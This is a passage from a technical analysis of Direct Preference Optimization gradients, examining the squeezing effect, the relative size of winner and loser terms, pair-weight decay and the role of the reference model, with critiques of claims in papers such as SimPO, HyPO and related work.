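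*Gradient-Gated DPO* repeats these simulations and reports extreme squeezing for the unlikely class, but its update "effectively freezes" at a change of about 3 × 10^−6, whereas the top class rose by a large amount in the original run. The difference could be explained by a starting distribution that already had almost all its probability on one class, because that class would have almost nothing left to gain. The log-probabilities of the other classes could still be falling quickly, and a plot of probabilities alone may not show this.

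### The curvature account

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* analyses the same fixed-feature model, but follows the whole residual g = p − e instead of single tokens. Its main equation follows from the formula for d log p_i. Multiplying that formula by p_i gives the change in each probability, which in matrix form is

dp = H dz, with H = Diag(p) − pp^T

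H is also the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of −log p_c with respect to the logits, and it is the same for every token c. It therefore describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Since e is constant, g changes by the same amount as p. To first order in s, one step gives

Winner term: g(new) = (I − sH) g

Loser term: g(new) = (I + sH) g

For any vector v, v^T H v is the variance of v's entries under p, which is positive unless all the entries are equal. The entries of g sum to zero, so g lies entirely in directions of positive curvature. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, a small winner step multiplies the component of g by 1 − sλ, and a small loser step multiplies it by 1 + sλ. The winner term therefore shrinks its own residual, while the loser term enlarges its own, and each residual changes fastest where the curvature is highest.

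In the third example, the non-zero eigenvalues are about 0.155, 0.022 and 0.006. The eigenvector for the largest is roughly (0.75, −0.66, −0.07, −0.02), so a step along it mostly moves probability between the top token and token 2 and barely changes that of the loser, token 4. This direction accounts for 0.074 of the top token's gain of 0.080, which helps explain why pushing down token 4 mostly takes probability from token 2.

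The paper demonstrates the expansion with three classes and 1,000 features. The model first trains normally on class 0 for ten epochs, then on class 1 with a negative learning rate. Both components of the residual then grow quickly, and probability moves from classes 1 and 2 to class 0. The paper concludes that expansion along high-curvature directions is the root cause of the squeezing effect, and uses that conclusion to design a modified optimiser.

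"Root cause" is too strong, because the residual also grows without the kind of squeezing seen in the third example. Over a step of s = 0.1, its length grows by about 3.8 per cent in the second example, where every alternative gains, and by only 0.4 per cent in the third, where every token except the top one loses probability. The growth is also limited, because a residual can be no longer than √2 and the eigenvalues of H, which sum to 1 − C, shrink towards zero as the distribution becomes certain. The analysis identifies the directions in which probability moves fastest, but whether a given alternative gains or loses still depends on the sign of p_i + p_l − C.

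The paper's terminology can also mislead. It uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as names for the same thing, although its three-class simulation has no winner term. When the learning rate is negative, the "ground-truth" class is the loser, so the fall the paper derives in that class's probability is the intended effect of the loser term, not a fall in the winner's probability.

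### Where a single softmax stops describing a language model

The results proved so far about squeezing cover only the loser term. Adding the winner term changes the result at the first differing token, where p cancels between the two terms. In the third example, with token 2 as the winner and token 4 as the loser, the loser term alone lowers token 2's log-probability by 0.732 per unit of s, but the winner term raises it by 1.657, for a net gain of 0.925. The loser's log-probability falls by 1.075, and those of tokens 1 and 3 each fall by 0.075. The top token now loses probability, and the tokens outside the pair keep the same proportions to each other.

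Razin and colleagues prove that the winner never loses probability in this setting, with one-token responses and fixed features. They conclude that the squeezing effect cannot fully explain likelihood displacement, and that an explanation must include how the features change during training. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that they analyse only the negative gradient. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar, and leave the interaction of the two terms to future work. *Gradient-Gated DPO* summarises Ren and Sutherland's logistic-regression result as a decline in both the chosen and rejected responses, but in their model that can happen only if the winner term is missing.

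In the suffix, only the loser term acts on the loser's logits, so the third example applies there directly. But the step sharpens the model's prediction of how the loser's text continues. If the logits were free parameters, the winner's probability would still rise, so its fall in real runs must come through the shared weights.

The top token at each position doesn't necessarily belong to a good response. Ren and Sutherland note that squeezing only reinforces what the model already favoured. Ren adds that joining the top tokens from every position of a given text may not even produce a grammatical string, because each one is predicted from that text and not from the top tokens before it.

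The logits of a real model cannot move independently either. Its last layer computes all of them from a feature vector with D entries, typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary often has more than 50,000 tokens. The logits can still follow their gradient exactly for a single context with fixed features, but generally not for many contexts at once. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) arranges the logits of all contexts in one matrix and shows that a gradient step can change it only by a matrix of rank at most 2D. The gradient with respect to the logits typically has a higher rank, so no step through that layer can reproduce it. The four-token figures give each term's push at one position, but the resulting movement also depends on the pushes at all the other positions.

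## Checking when the loser term outweighs the winner term

Whether the loser term is larger than the winner term depends on the quantity with respect to which the loss is differentiated. Papers that trace instability to the loser term usually argue that it is larger, and several add that it grows without limit as the loser becomes improbable. For log-probabilities, the two terms are always equal in size. For probabilities, the loser's derivative can be billions of times larger. For logits, the loser term is often larger, but each token's residual has a fixed maximum length. The logit comparison is the closest of the three to what training changes.

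### One step in different units

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the DPO loss for a reference model that gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1. Suppose both answers are one token long, β is 0.1 and training is about to begin, so the pair weight is 0.05. The last two rows below assume that the logits can move freely, and their values are per unit of s, the learning rate times the pair weight.

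| | Winner | Loser | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the loss by log-probability | −0.05 | +0.05 | Equal |
| Derivative by probability | −0.125 | +0.5 | Loser, 4 times |
| Derivative by the ratio π_θ/π_ref | −0.05 | +0.05 | Equal |
| Derivative by the answer's own logit, both terms added | −0.05 | +0.05 | Equal |
| Resulting change in log-probability | +0.70 | −1.30 | Loser, 1.9 times |
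| Resulting change in probability | +0.28 | −0.13 | Winner, 2.2 times |

All six rows describe the same step. The derivative with respect to probability is four times larger for the loser, yet the step adds about twice as much probability to the winner as it takes from the loser. (The other 0.15 of the winner's gain comes from the remaining answers.) The derivative gives the change in the loss per unit of probability moved. It doesn't give the amount of probability a step will move, which is tiny for an improbable response.

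In general, dividing the log-probability derivatives by the probabilities gives

∂L/∂π_w = −β(1 − a)/π_w

∂L/∂π_l = +β(1 − a)/π_l

so the loser's derivative is π_w/π_l times the winner's in size. Yan and colleagues derive this ratio and infer that the loser's likelihood must fall faster and faster. They also show that the loser's derivative diverges for β below 1. When the gap is large, 1 − a is close to e^−βD, which is proportional to π_l^β if the winner's probability stays fixed. The derivative is then proportional to π_l^(β−1). At β = 0.1, a loser that becomes ten billion times less probable has its 1 − a cut by a factor of 10, and its derivative rises by a factor of a billion. At β = 1 the derivative levels off, and above 1 it goes to zero. The calculation is correct.

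Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) had earlier made a similar argument in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, but they differentiate with respect to the two ratios of policy to reference probability. The ratio of the loser's derivative to the winner's is then e^D instead of π_w/π_l. In the earlier worked example, where the log-probabilities are −250 and −272 and D is 10 nats, this ratio is about 22,000, compared with about 3.6 billion for Yan and colleagues. Before training, the two values are 1 and about 163,000. Feng and colleagues state that the loser's derivative is larger for every preference pair, but this is true only when D is above zero. They report no experiments, and they base their conclusions about DPO's sensitivity to earlier fine-tuning on a plot that assumes gradient descent can change the two probabilities directly.

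The ratio π_w/π_l also depends heavily on the lengths of the responses. If the winner has 50 more tokens than the loser, at about 1.3 nats each, it is about 10^28 times less probable, and by this measure its derivative is larger than the loser's by the same factor. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) claims that standard DPO is always imbalanced towards the loser, but this requires the extra assumption that the winner is the more probable response.

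### Claims of exploding gradients

Several papers argue from the divergent derivative that updates can explode. Tan (2025), in *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, argues that the factor 1/π_l can produce extremely large gradients and so destabilise training. Cho and colleagues refer to "unbounded updates and numerical issues". Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, write the loser's part of the weight gradient as ∇π_l/π_l and conclude that its norm becomes extremely large as π_l goes to zero.

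This conclusion treats ∇π_l as though it kept its size while π_l shrank. For softmax probabilities it does not. At each position of the loser,

∇_z π_l = π_l (e_l − p)

and multiplying by β(1 − a)/π_l gives β(1 − a)(e_l − p), the loser term derived earlier. The small probability cancels, just as it does for a single token. In the worked example the derivative by π_l is about 3.6 × 10^116, and the factor π_l in the next link of the chain is about 7 × 10^−119, which brings the product back to 0.027 times the residual. For the same pair, the derivative was already about 10^111 before the first update. If numbers like these set the size of an update, no DPO run on long responses would survive its first step.

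Supervised fine-tuning would look just as unstable by this measure, but nobody takes that as a reason to expect it to be unstable in practice. Its loss is −log π(y), whose derivative with respect to π(y) is −1/π(y), or about −10^107 for a response with a log-probability of −247.

If a program computes response probabilities explicitly, a value as small as 10^−118 rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Standard DPO code avoids this by adding log-probabilities.

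Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same quotient to argue for the weaker claim that updates are stronger for responses that are already improbable. This is partly true in logit space, where an unlikely token has a longer residual than a likely one. But the residual has a maximum length, and the effect applies to unlikely winners as much as to unlikely losers. They also warn of strong updates on mislabelled pairs, which the policy ranks in the opposite order to their labels. The pair weight does rise for such pairs, but never above β, twice its starting value.

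Tan proposes a replacement loss whose main part is −m e^−m, where m is the margin, and argues that its exponential factor shrinks much faster than 1/π_l grows, which is false for β below 1. The factor e^−m is proportional to π_l^β, as in DPO, so the derivative with respect to π_l still diverges as π_l approaches 0. It diverges slightly faster than DPO's because of an extra factor of m − 1. The derivatives with respect to log π_l go to zero for both losses. Tan's argument therefore can't explain why one loss would be more stable than the other, and the paper's experiments compare win rates, not gradients.

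A change of variable also lies behind a comparison with reward models. Yan and colleagues note that, in training a separate reward model, the derivatives by the winner's reward and the loser's reward are equal and opposite, and they conclude that the problem is absent there. Ma and colleagues compare the two methods in the same way. But DPO has rewards as well, the implicit ones β log(π_θ/π_ref), and its derivatives by those are −(1 − a) and +(1 − a). The contrast comes from differentiating one loss by rewards and the other by probabilities. (Yan and colleagues also found reward-model training steadier in practice, which is separate evidence and doesn't depend on this argument.)

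Ma and colleagues' own first theorem supports the logit reading. They give each complete response a single logit, and assume that the weight gradients of different logits have equal length and are nearly orthogonal. Under those assumptions, a DPO update with β = 1 raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount. In their second theorem, each response's change in probability is proportional to its current probability, so the probability of an already improbable loser falls only slightly.

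The same holds for real token sequences in the appendix of *3D-Properties*, where Yan and colleagues find that the two responses' logit gradients are "at the same scale level". Both gradients share a factor of approximately β(1 − a) when the loser is improbable, so both vanish as π_l goes to zero, although Yan and colleagues claim in the main text that the loser's gradient goes to infinity. They accept that DPO may not be numerically unstable for single tokens, but argue that the problem returns when tokens combine into a response. Combining tokens adds more positions, each with a gradient of the same bounded form, and doesn't bring back a factor of 1/π_l.

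### Residual length

The two terms share a pair weight, so at any position their relative size depends on the lengths of the residuals. For a token y in the data,

‖p − e_y‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ_{i≠y} p_i²

The sum depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If it is spread thinly over a large vocabulary, the sum is close to zero and the residual's length is close to 1 − p_y. If a single other token has all of it, the length is √2 (1 − p_y). All other cases lie in between:

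| Probability of the token in the data | Shortest residual | Longest residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Successful training moves winner tokens up this table, where their residuals shrink to zero, and loser tokens down it, where their residuals end between 1 and √2. The loser term therefore dominates in logit space, since it stays close to full length while the winner term vanishes.

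In the four-token distributions used earlier, which give typical figures, the likely winner (p_w = 0.70) has a residual of length 0.37, and the unlikely loser (p_l = 0.005) has one of length 1.34, which is 3.6 times as long. With free logits, each term changes its own token's log-probability at a rate equal to the squared length of its residual, so the loser's log-probability falls about 13 times as fast as the winner's rises. These figures apply only in the suffix, because p cancels between the two terms at the first differing token.

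A loser token does not dominate in this way if the model still assigns it a high probability. At p_l = 0.50 in the flatter four-token distribution, its residual has length 0.60. The length exceeds 1 only when p_l is less than half the collision probability C.

Cho and colleagues' contour plots also show, without relying on gradients with respect to probability, that lowering the loser's probability alone can bring the loss toward zero at any nonzero winner probability. (The margin is unbounded at π_l = 0, though they describe the loss as unbounded there.) Raising the winner's probability has a limited effect because it cannot exceed 1. Starting from 0.4, the winner can add at most 0.92 nats to the gap, which at β = 0.1 raises a from 0.50 to only 0.52. But a long winning response that starts at a log-probability of −247 nats could add up to 247 to the gap, far more than DPO requires. So the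 winner is short of room in one-token answers and at single tokens the model has already learned, but not in most complete responses.

### From one token to a whole response

The logit gradient of a complete response is the list of its token gradients, so its squared length is the sum of theirs. Outside the shared prefix and the first differing token, the loser term is longer than the winner term when

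Σ over loser positions of ‖p − e_l‖² > Σ over winner positions of ‖p − e_w‖²

Neither β nor the reference model affects this comparison.

A large gap in log-probability doesn't guarantee a large difference between these sums. In the worked example, the probability-space ratio is 3.6 billion. With 200 tokens in each response, the winner's −250 nats average −1.25 per token and the loser's −272 average −1.36, which correspond to token probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.26. If every token had its response's average log-probability, and the remaining probability were spread in the same way, the loser's gradient would be only about 4 per cent longer than the winner's.

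Response length has a larger effect. If the residuals at all tokens have the same norm, the norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 400-token loser has a gradient twice as large as a 100-token winner. This holds in logit space, where each position has its own coordinates. In weight space, gradients from different positions can reinforce or cancel one another, so the square root rule is only a starting point for comparing long and short responses.

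Real text is also uneven, and **a few unlikely tokens** can supply nearly all of the gradient. Compare two losers of 100 tokens, both with a log-probability of −7.9, and suppose that at each position one other token has all the remaining probability:

| | Token probabilities | Gradient length before the pair weight | Largest share of squared length from one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even loser | 100 tokens at 0.924 | 1.07 | 1% |
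| Uneven loser | 99 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.001 | 1.42 | 99% |

Both responses average −0.079 nats per token, so they look quite likely under the model. But in the second, the model confidently rejects one token, where the residual has almost maximum length and squeezing can be strong. Total and average log-probabilities hide this, which is a good reason to inspect losers token by token.

Which side has more of these tokens depends on where the data came from. A loser written by another model may contain many tokens to which the policy assigns low probability from the start. But Yan and colleagues describe a common practice in mathematics training of pairing a textbook solution as the winner with the model's own wrong answer as the loser. The low-probability tokens are then mostly in the winner, and at equal lengths the winner term should be larger early in training.

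### How quickly the pair weight fades

Since the residual of a rejected token does not shrink, only the factor 1 − a can reduce the loser term. It acts as a brake, which tightens as the gap grows. At β = 0.1:

| Gap D, in nats | 1 − a | Pair weight | Steps needed, relative to the first 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 8.1 |
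| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 56 |

The pair weight falls slowly as the gap grows. It drops to about a quarter of its starting value when the gap reaches 20 nats, and once a is close to 1, each further halving takes another 6.9 nats.

The last column comes from a simple model in which the logits are free, the same pair repeats and the residuals keep their lengths. Each step then raises D by ηβ(1 − a)S, where η is the learning rate and S is the squared length of the gradient of D with respect to the logits. Treating the steps as continuous and integrating gives

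βD + e^βD − 1 = ηβ²S × (number of steps)

For large gaps, D therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. It never stops growing, so DPO keeps training on pairs that are already ranked correctly, but the growth slows, and each further 10 nats takes almost three times as many steps as the previous 10.

Real runs differ from the model in at least two ways. They usually pass through the data only a few times, so new pairs keep arriving with most of their starting weight, even after the weights of earlier pairs have shrunk. Most also use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each gradient component by a running measure of its recent size. If the pair weights all shrink together, that division restores part of the update, so the shrinking weights slow training less than the table suggests.

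Ren argues that squeezing intensifies late in DPO because the loser's probability keeps falling. The residual does lengthen as that happens, but the pair weight falls too, and the size of the gradient on the logits is the product of the two. For a loser token at p_l = 0.50, the product starts at 0.030, from a pair weight of 0.05 and a residual length of 0.60. If the model comes to reject that token completely, the product can be at most 0.038 at a gap of 10 nats, 0.017 at 20 and 0.001 at 50. The gradient can therefore grow for a while, but the fall in the pair weight eventually outweighs the longer residual. Ren's account fits best in the middle of training, or for losers with a few very unlikely tokens and a small overall gap.

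### The "vulnerable region"

Zhang and colleagues accept that the factor β(1 − a) suppresses extremely easy negatives. They are concerned about moderately easy ones, for which a lies between 0.8 and 0.99. They call this range a "vulnerable region" because the factor, which is then between 0.2β and 0.01β, leaves some gradient, and they describe the loser's raw gradient as large and noisy.

At β = 0.1, the region runs from a gap of about 14 nats to one of about 46, so a pair can spend a long time in it. Across the region, the pair weight falls from 40 to 2 per cent of its starting value. The paper's appendix bases its argument on variance, which scales with the square of that weight. If the residuals vary as much as before, the loser term's variance therefore falls from 16 to 0.04 per cent of its starting value. It could stay significant only if the residuals became much more variable, and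 their maximum length of √2 per token limits how variable they can become. The gradient therefore persists in this region but does not suddenly become destructive.

The figures they give for the region are inconsistent at the low end of their range for β. They put the loser's log-probability between −10 and −5 and β between 0.1 and 1. The reference model's log-probability is at most zero, so Δ_l cannot be below −10, and the loser can contribute at most 10 nats to the gap. If the winner's log-probability hasn't changed, a is then at most 0.73 at β = 0.1, which is outside the region. The figures are consistent at β = 1, where the region covers gaps of only 1.4 to 4.6 nats.

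Zhang and colleagues also say that the residual gradient is worst at high β. Whether this is true depends on what one holds fixed. For a given a, the weight β(1 − a) is proportional to β, so they are right. For a given gap, raising β also raises a, and the weight first grows and then collapses:

| β | D = 0 | D = 5 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
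| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.0036 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.00002 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.0067 | 0.000000002 |

For a fixed gap D, the pair weight peaks at βD ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28/D. For every gap in the vulnerable region at β = 0.1, this peak lies at a β below 0.1, so a higher β would weaken the loser term on those pairs. A higher β does strengthen the loser term in the first steps, when D is near zero and the pair weight is β/2, but it strengthens the winner term by the same factor.

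A pair with a negligible loss also has a small weight, which counts against the paper's claim that an easy negative can combine a negligible loss with a large gradient. The loss is −log a, and 1 − a is never greater than −log a, so the pair weight, β(1 − a), is at most β times the loss. At β = 0.1, a pair with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of at most 0.001, and its loser term has a length of at most 0.0014 at any one token.

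These bounds mean that the loser term can be much larger than the winner term and slow to fade, but it does not explode as the loser's probability goes to zero. For example, a model might predict each of a winner's 200 tokens with probability 0.99 and give almost no probability to each of a loser's 200 tokens. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the loser term in logit space can be 100 times as long as the winner term, but its length is at most 1.0. That maximum falls to 0.54 at a gap of 10 nats, 0.09 at 30 and 0.013 at 50.

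## Accounting for the reference model

The reference model affects a DPO pair only through the pair weight, which multiplies the winner and loser terms alike. Rearranging the margin makes this visible. Let G be the gap between winner and loser in the policy's raw log-probabilities, and G_ref the same gap in the reference model's:

G = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)

G_ref = log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)

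m = βD = β(G − G_ref)

Training changes G but not G_ref. G_ref is therefore a constant offset for each pair, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes it, and its derivative is zero.

Zhang and colleagues mistakenly include reference gradients in their main text, which gives the bracket (g_w − g_w,ref) − (g_l − g_l,ref). This error matters because a model could not train on that bracket. Both models are evaluated on the same token at each position, so the one-hot vectors cancel and only the difference between the two predictions remains. That difference is zero at every position at the start of training, so the gradient would be zero and the policy would never change.

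Across a batch, the reference model can still change the direction of the update, because the pair weights set how much each pair contributes to the sum. The reference model usually supplies the policy's starting weights too, and *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this is done for stable optimisation. Those starting weights determine the residuals at the first step, so changing the reference model but keeping the same starting weights leaves these residuals unchanged. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the reference model differently, adding a penalty on the reference model's own greedy response (produced by always taking the most likely token), which brings a third response into the gradient.

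### Losers that were unlikely from the start

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, D is zero and 1 − a is 0.5 for every pair, however improbable the loser already is. Suppose both models give the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −80, which makes the winner about 10^17 times more probable. With β = 0.1, the pair weight is still 0.05. Without a reference model, the margin would be 0.1 × 40 = 4 and 1 − a would be 0.018, so the pair's starting weight would be about 1/28 as large.

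The brake therefore depends on how far the model has moved since training began, not on how confident it is. Zhang and colleagues miss this when they argue that a confidently rejected loser drives Δ_l towards minus infinity and a towards 1. This is true only if the loser became improbable during training. If it was equally improbable under the reference model, Δ_l starts at 0 and a at 0.5. It then has more weight than any loser in their "vulnerable region", where a is at least 0.8.

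These losers also tend to contain tokens with the longest residuals. For a token with probability near zero, a pair weight of 0.05 and a residual of up to 1.41 give a gradient of up to 0.071, more than twice the 0.030 of a loser token with probability 0.50. With off-policy losers, squeezing can therefore be strongest in the first steps, whereas Ren's account places it late in training. Many recipes raise the learning rate gradually over those steps, which weakens the effect but scales down the updates from all pairs equally.

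Yet Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that full weight on improbable losers can help. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems, first on correct GPT-4o answers and then by DPO, with correct GPT-4o answers as winners and programs that failed a test as losers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they drew a fixed pool of failed programs from each of several models and selected those that were either less or more likely per token under the reference model. Training on the less likely losers produced a better model for every source. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, 63.14 per cent of the trained model's programs passed, against 61.88 per cent with the more likely losers. Both sets of losers began with the same pair weight, so starting weights cannot explain the difference.

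Losers made of length-matched gibberish, despite their low probability, did not ruin the model, but they added little beyond what further training on the winners achieved. Cai and colleagues measured final accuracy, not the winner's probability or the gradient norm, so squeezing may have occurred without lowering scores on these tasks.

### Pairs that the reference model ranks the wrong way round

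The opposite case leaves a pair with too little weight. Let the reference model give the winner −80 and the loser −40, so that G_ref is −40. At β = 0.1:

| | Policy gap G | D | 1 − a in DPO | 1 − a without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| After a gain of 30 nats | −10 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Winner and loser equally likely | 0 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the loser is still e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable than the winner, but the pair's weight has fallen by 90%. If the logits are free and the lengths of the residuals stay constant, DPO needs about twelve times as many steps as the loss without a reference to make the two responses equally probable.

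In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Suqin Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction and describe pairs with a negative G_ref as pessimistic. (Suqin Yuan is not the Yuan who analysed shared prefixes and suffixes.) Every pair starts at D = 0, and 1 − a falls smoothly from 0.5 as D increases, with no abrupt change at zero, although the paper describes the gradient as shrinking exponentially as soon as D becomes positive. In its numerical example, G_ref = −3, G = −1 and β = 1 give 1 − a = 0.12. At β = 0.1 the same gaps give 0.45, so a gap of a few nats matters only when β is large.

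Pessimistic pairs are common. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, Yuan and colleagues found that about 45 per cent were pessimistic even under a Llama-3-8B model that had already undergone preference training. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that models with only supervised fine-tuning ranked 43.5 per cent (Mistral-7B) and 43.9 per cent (Tulu-2-7B) of validation pairs correctly. Training Mistral-7B with DPO at β = 0.1 raised its figure to only 49.5 per cent, even though the implicit reward ranked 71.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

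Length alone can make a pair pessimistic, without any error about quality, because Yuan and colleagues computed G_ref from total log-probabilities. If both responses average 1.25 nats per token, a winner with 32 more tokens than the loser has a G_ref of −40. Subtracting G_ref usefully removes this effect of length from the margin.

The proposed fix, a DPO variant called HyPO, replaces G_ref with max(0, G_ref). Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep their DPO weight, and pessimistic pairs get the weight in the last column of the table. Because the pair weight multiplies both terms, this change strengthens the loser term as much as the winner term.

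In a comparison on Llama-3-8B with the same starting model, reference model and settings, HyPO raised the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9 to 60.4 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the win rate corrected for answer length rose from 24.3 to 28.8 per cent. The uncorrected win rate rose more, from 21.9 to 28.5 per cent, which may mean the answers also became longer.

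That comparison used β = 0.01, which is small enough that 1 − a falls slowly as the margin grows. For the pair in the table, after a gain of 30 nats, 1 − a is 0.43 under DPO and 0.52 under HyPO. If premature satisfaction explains the improvement at this β, it must come mostly from pairs with reference gaps of hundreds of nats. Otherwise, the improvement has some other source, such as the heavier weight that HyPO gives pessimistic pairs from the first step.

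The paper's headline result, an average relative gain of 41.2 per cent over DPO, includes the effects of a better reference model and an extra fixed margin. In its ablation on Llama-3, the complete recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, of which the change to G_ref alone accounts for 4.7. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, HyPO scored lower than DPO with both the base Llama model (49.7 against 54.7) and the instruction-tuned one (70.3 against 73.5). These results contradict the paper's claim that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all downstream tasks relative to the baselines.

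Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise. If the rater made a mistake and the reference model's order is the right one, HyPO nearly doubles the starting weight of a wrong lesson in the example above. (They also say that β is the reciprocal of the strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty. In DPO the two are equal.)

The case for HyPO depends on the assumption that a policy should give the preferred response a higher raw probability than the rejected one, since the model samples from those probabilities. But a deployed model doesn't choose between two given responses, and it will almost never produce either one word for word. Liu and colleagues found that ranking accuracy can rise while answer quality falls. When they lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005 on Mistral-7B, the policy's ranking accuracy rose from 60.5 to 70.4 per cent, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score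 fell from 16.25 to 12.36.

### Removing the reference model

The simplest loss without a reference model sets G_ref to zero, so that m = βG. Liu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which is the same as using a uniform distribution over responses as the reference model. Pairs whose loser is already much less likely than the winner then start with little weight, while pairs that the policy ranks wrongly keep their weight.

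In their tests on Mistral-7B, with the best β for each loss, the version without a reference scored 12.84 and DPO scored 16.25. The reference-free version ranked more pairs correctly (69.7 against 60.5 per cent), but its answers were about twice as long as DPO's. The pair weights may explain the extra length. A long winner paired with a short loser usually has a negative G and a heavy weight, while a short winner paired with a long loser has a positive G and hardly any weight. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that push the model toward longer answers. At β = 100, the best value for this loss, 1 − a drops sharply, from above 0.99 when the winner trails by 0.05 nats to below 0.01 when it leads by as much.

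SimPO, a widely used loss without a reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response and subtracts a fixed target margin γ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The constant γ replaces βG_ref and has the same value for every pair. Dividing by length changes the relative size of the two terms, whereas removing the reference model does not. If all per-token residuals have the same norm, the logit gradient of a 400-token loser has twice the norm of a 100-token winner's under DPO, but half the norm under SimPO.

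SimPO's protection against easy losers depends on its settings. For the pair with log-probabilities of −40 and −80, suppose both responses have 100 tokens and γ is 1. At β = 2, 1 − a is 0.55, slightly above its starting value of 0.5 in DPO. At β = 10, it is 0.05. Yuan and colleagues tried both values of β in their runs.

In those runs, SimPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was higher than DPO's for all four starting models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. This does not conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, because SimPO also adds length normalisation and a margin, while they removed the reference model and changed nothing else but β. Together, the results suggest that these additions account for much of SimPO's advantage. The *Guide* also cites the memory saved by removing the reference model, but precomputing the reference log-probabilities saves that memory too.

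The target margin can also vary from pair to pair. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, raise it for pairs that the model already separates clearly and lower it for ambiguous ones, on the grounds that ambiguous pairs are more likely to have wrong labels. A larger margin means a larger 1 − a, so clear pairs keep more of their weight than they would with a fixed margin. This variant beat plain SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct by 6.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, which is further evidence that weight on well-separated pairs is not always wasted. (The printed formula for the SimPO version has y_w in both rewards, so they would cancel. The second should have y_l.)

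Lowering β in ordinary DPO is a milder way to loosen the hold of the reference model. The second column below gives the gap at which 1 − a has fallen to 0.05, and the others the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores that Liu and colleagues measured:

| β | Gap D at which 1 − a = 0.05, in nats | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 147 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
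| 0.01 | 294 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 589 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Both models did best with a β much smaller than the usual default, but Tulu-2-7B collapsed when β became too small. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β concentrates very large probability changes on a few tokens. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability, which is consistent with the longer answers they saw at low β. The margin depends only on log-ratios summed over whole responses, so it doesn't prevent one token's probability from changing much more than the rest.

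### Using a stronger reference model, or several

If the reference model is not the policy's starting point, D does not start at zero. Suppose the policy begins with a gap of −12 nats on some pair and a stronger reference model has a gap of +20. Then D is −32, and at β = 0.1 the pair starts with 1 − a = 0.96. On a pair where the reference model's gap is lower than the policy's, 1 − a starts below 0.5. A stronger reference model therefore gives more weight to the pairs on which it separates winner from loser better than the policy does.

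Liu and colleagues tried two stronger reference models, with the best β for each combination:

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each model improved with the reference from its own family (Tulu-2-7B descends from Llama 2) and did worse with the other. Tulu-2-7B degenerated with the Mistral reference at β = 0.1 and below. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference model has to be compatible with the policy, though four combinations are little evidence for a general rule. In the best result, the trained model only caught up with its Mistral reference, which scores 20.55 by itself. Yuan and colleagues likewise found a benefit from a reference of the same architecture already trained with SimPO. Without that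 reference, the complete HyPO recipe scored 4.1 points lower on average.

**Several reference models** can enter the loss in at least two ways, both from the 2024 multi-reference paper. One method, MDPO, averages the DPO losses for the separate references with weights α_k. The gradient of a pair is then the usual bracket multiplied by

−β Σ_k α_k (1 − a_k)

where a_k is the value of a under reference k. The other method, MRPO, combines the references into one:

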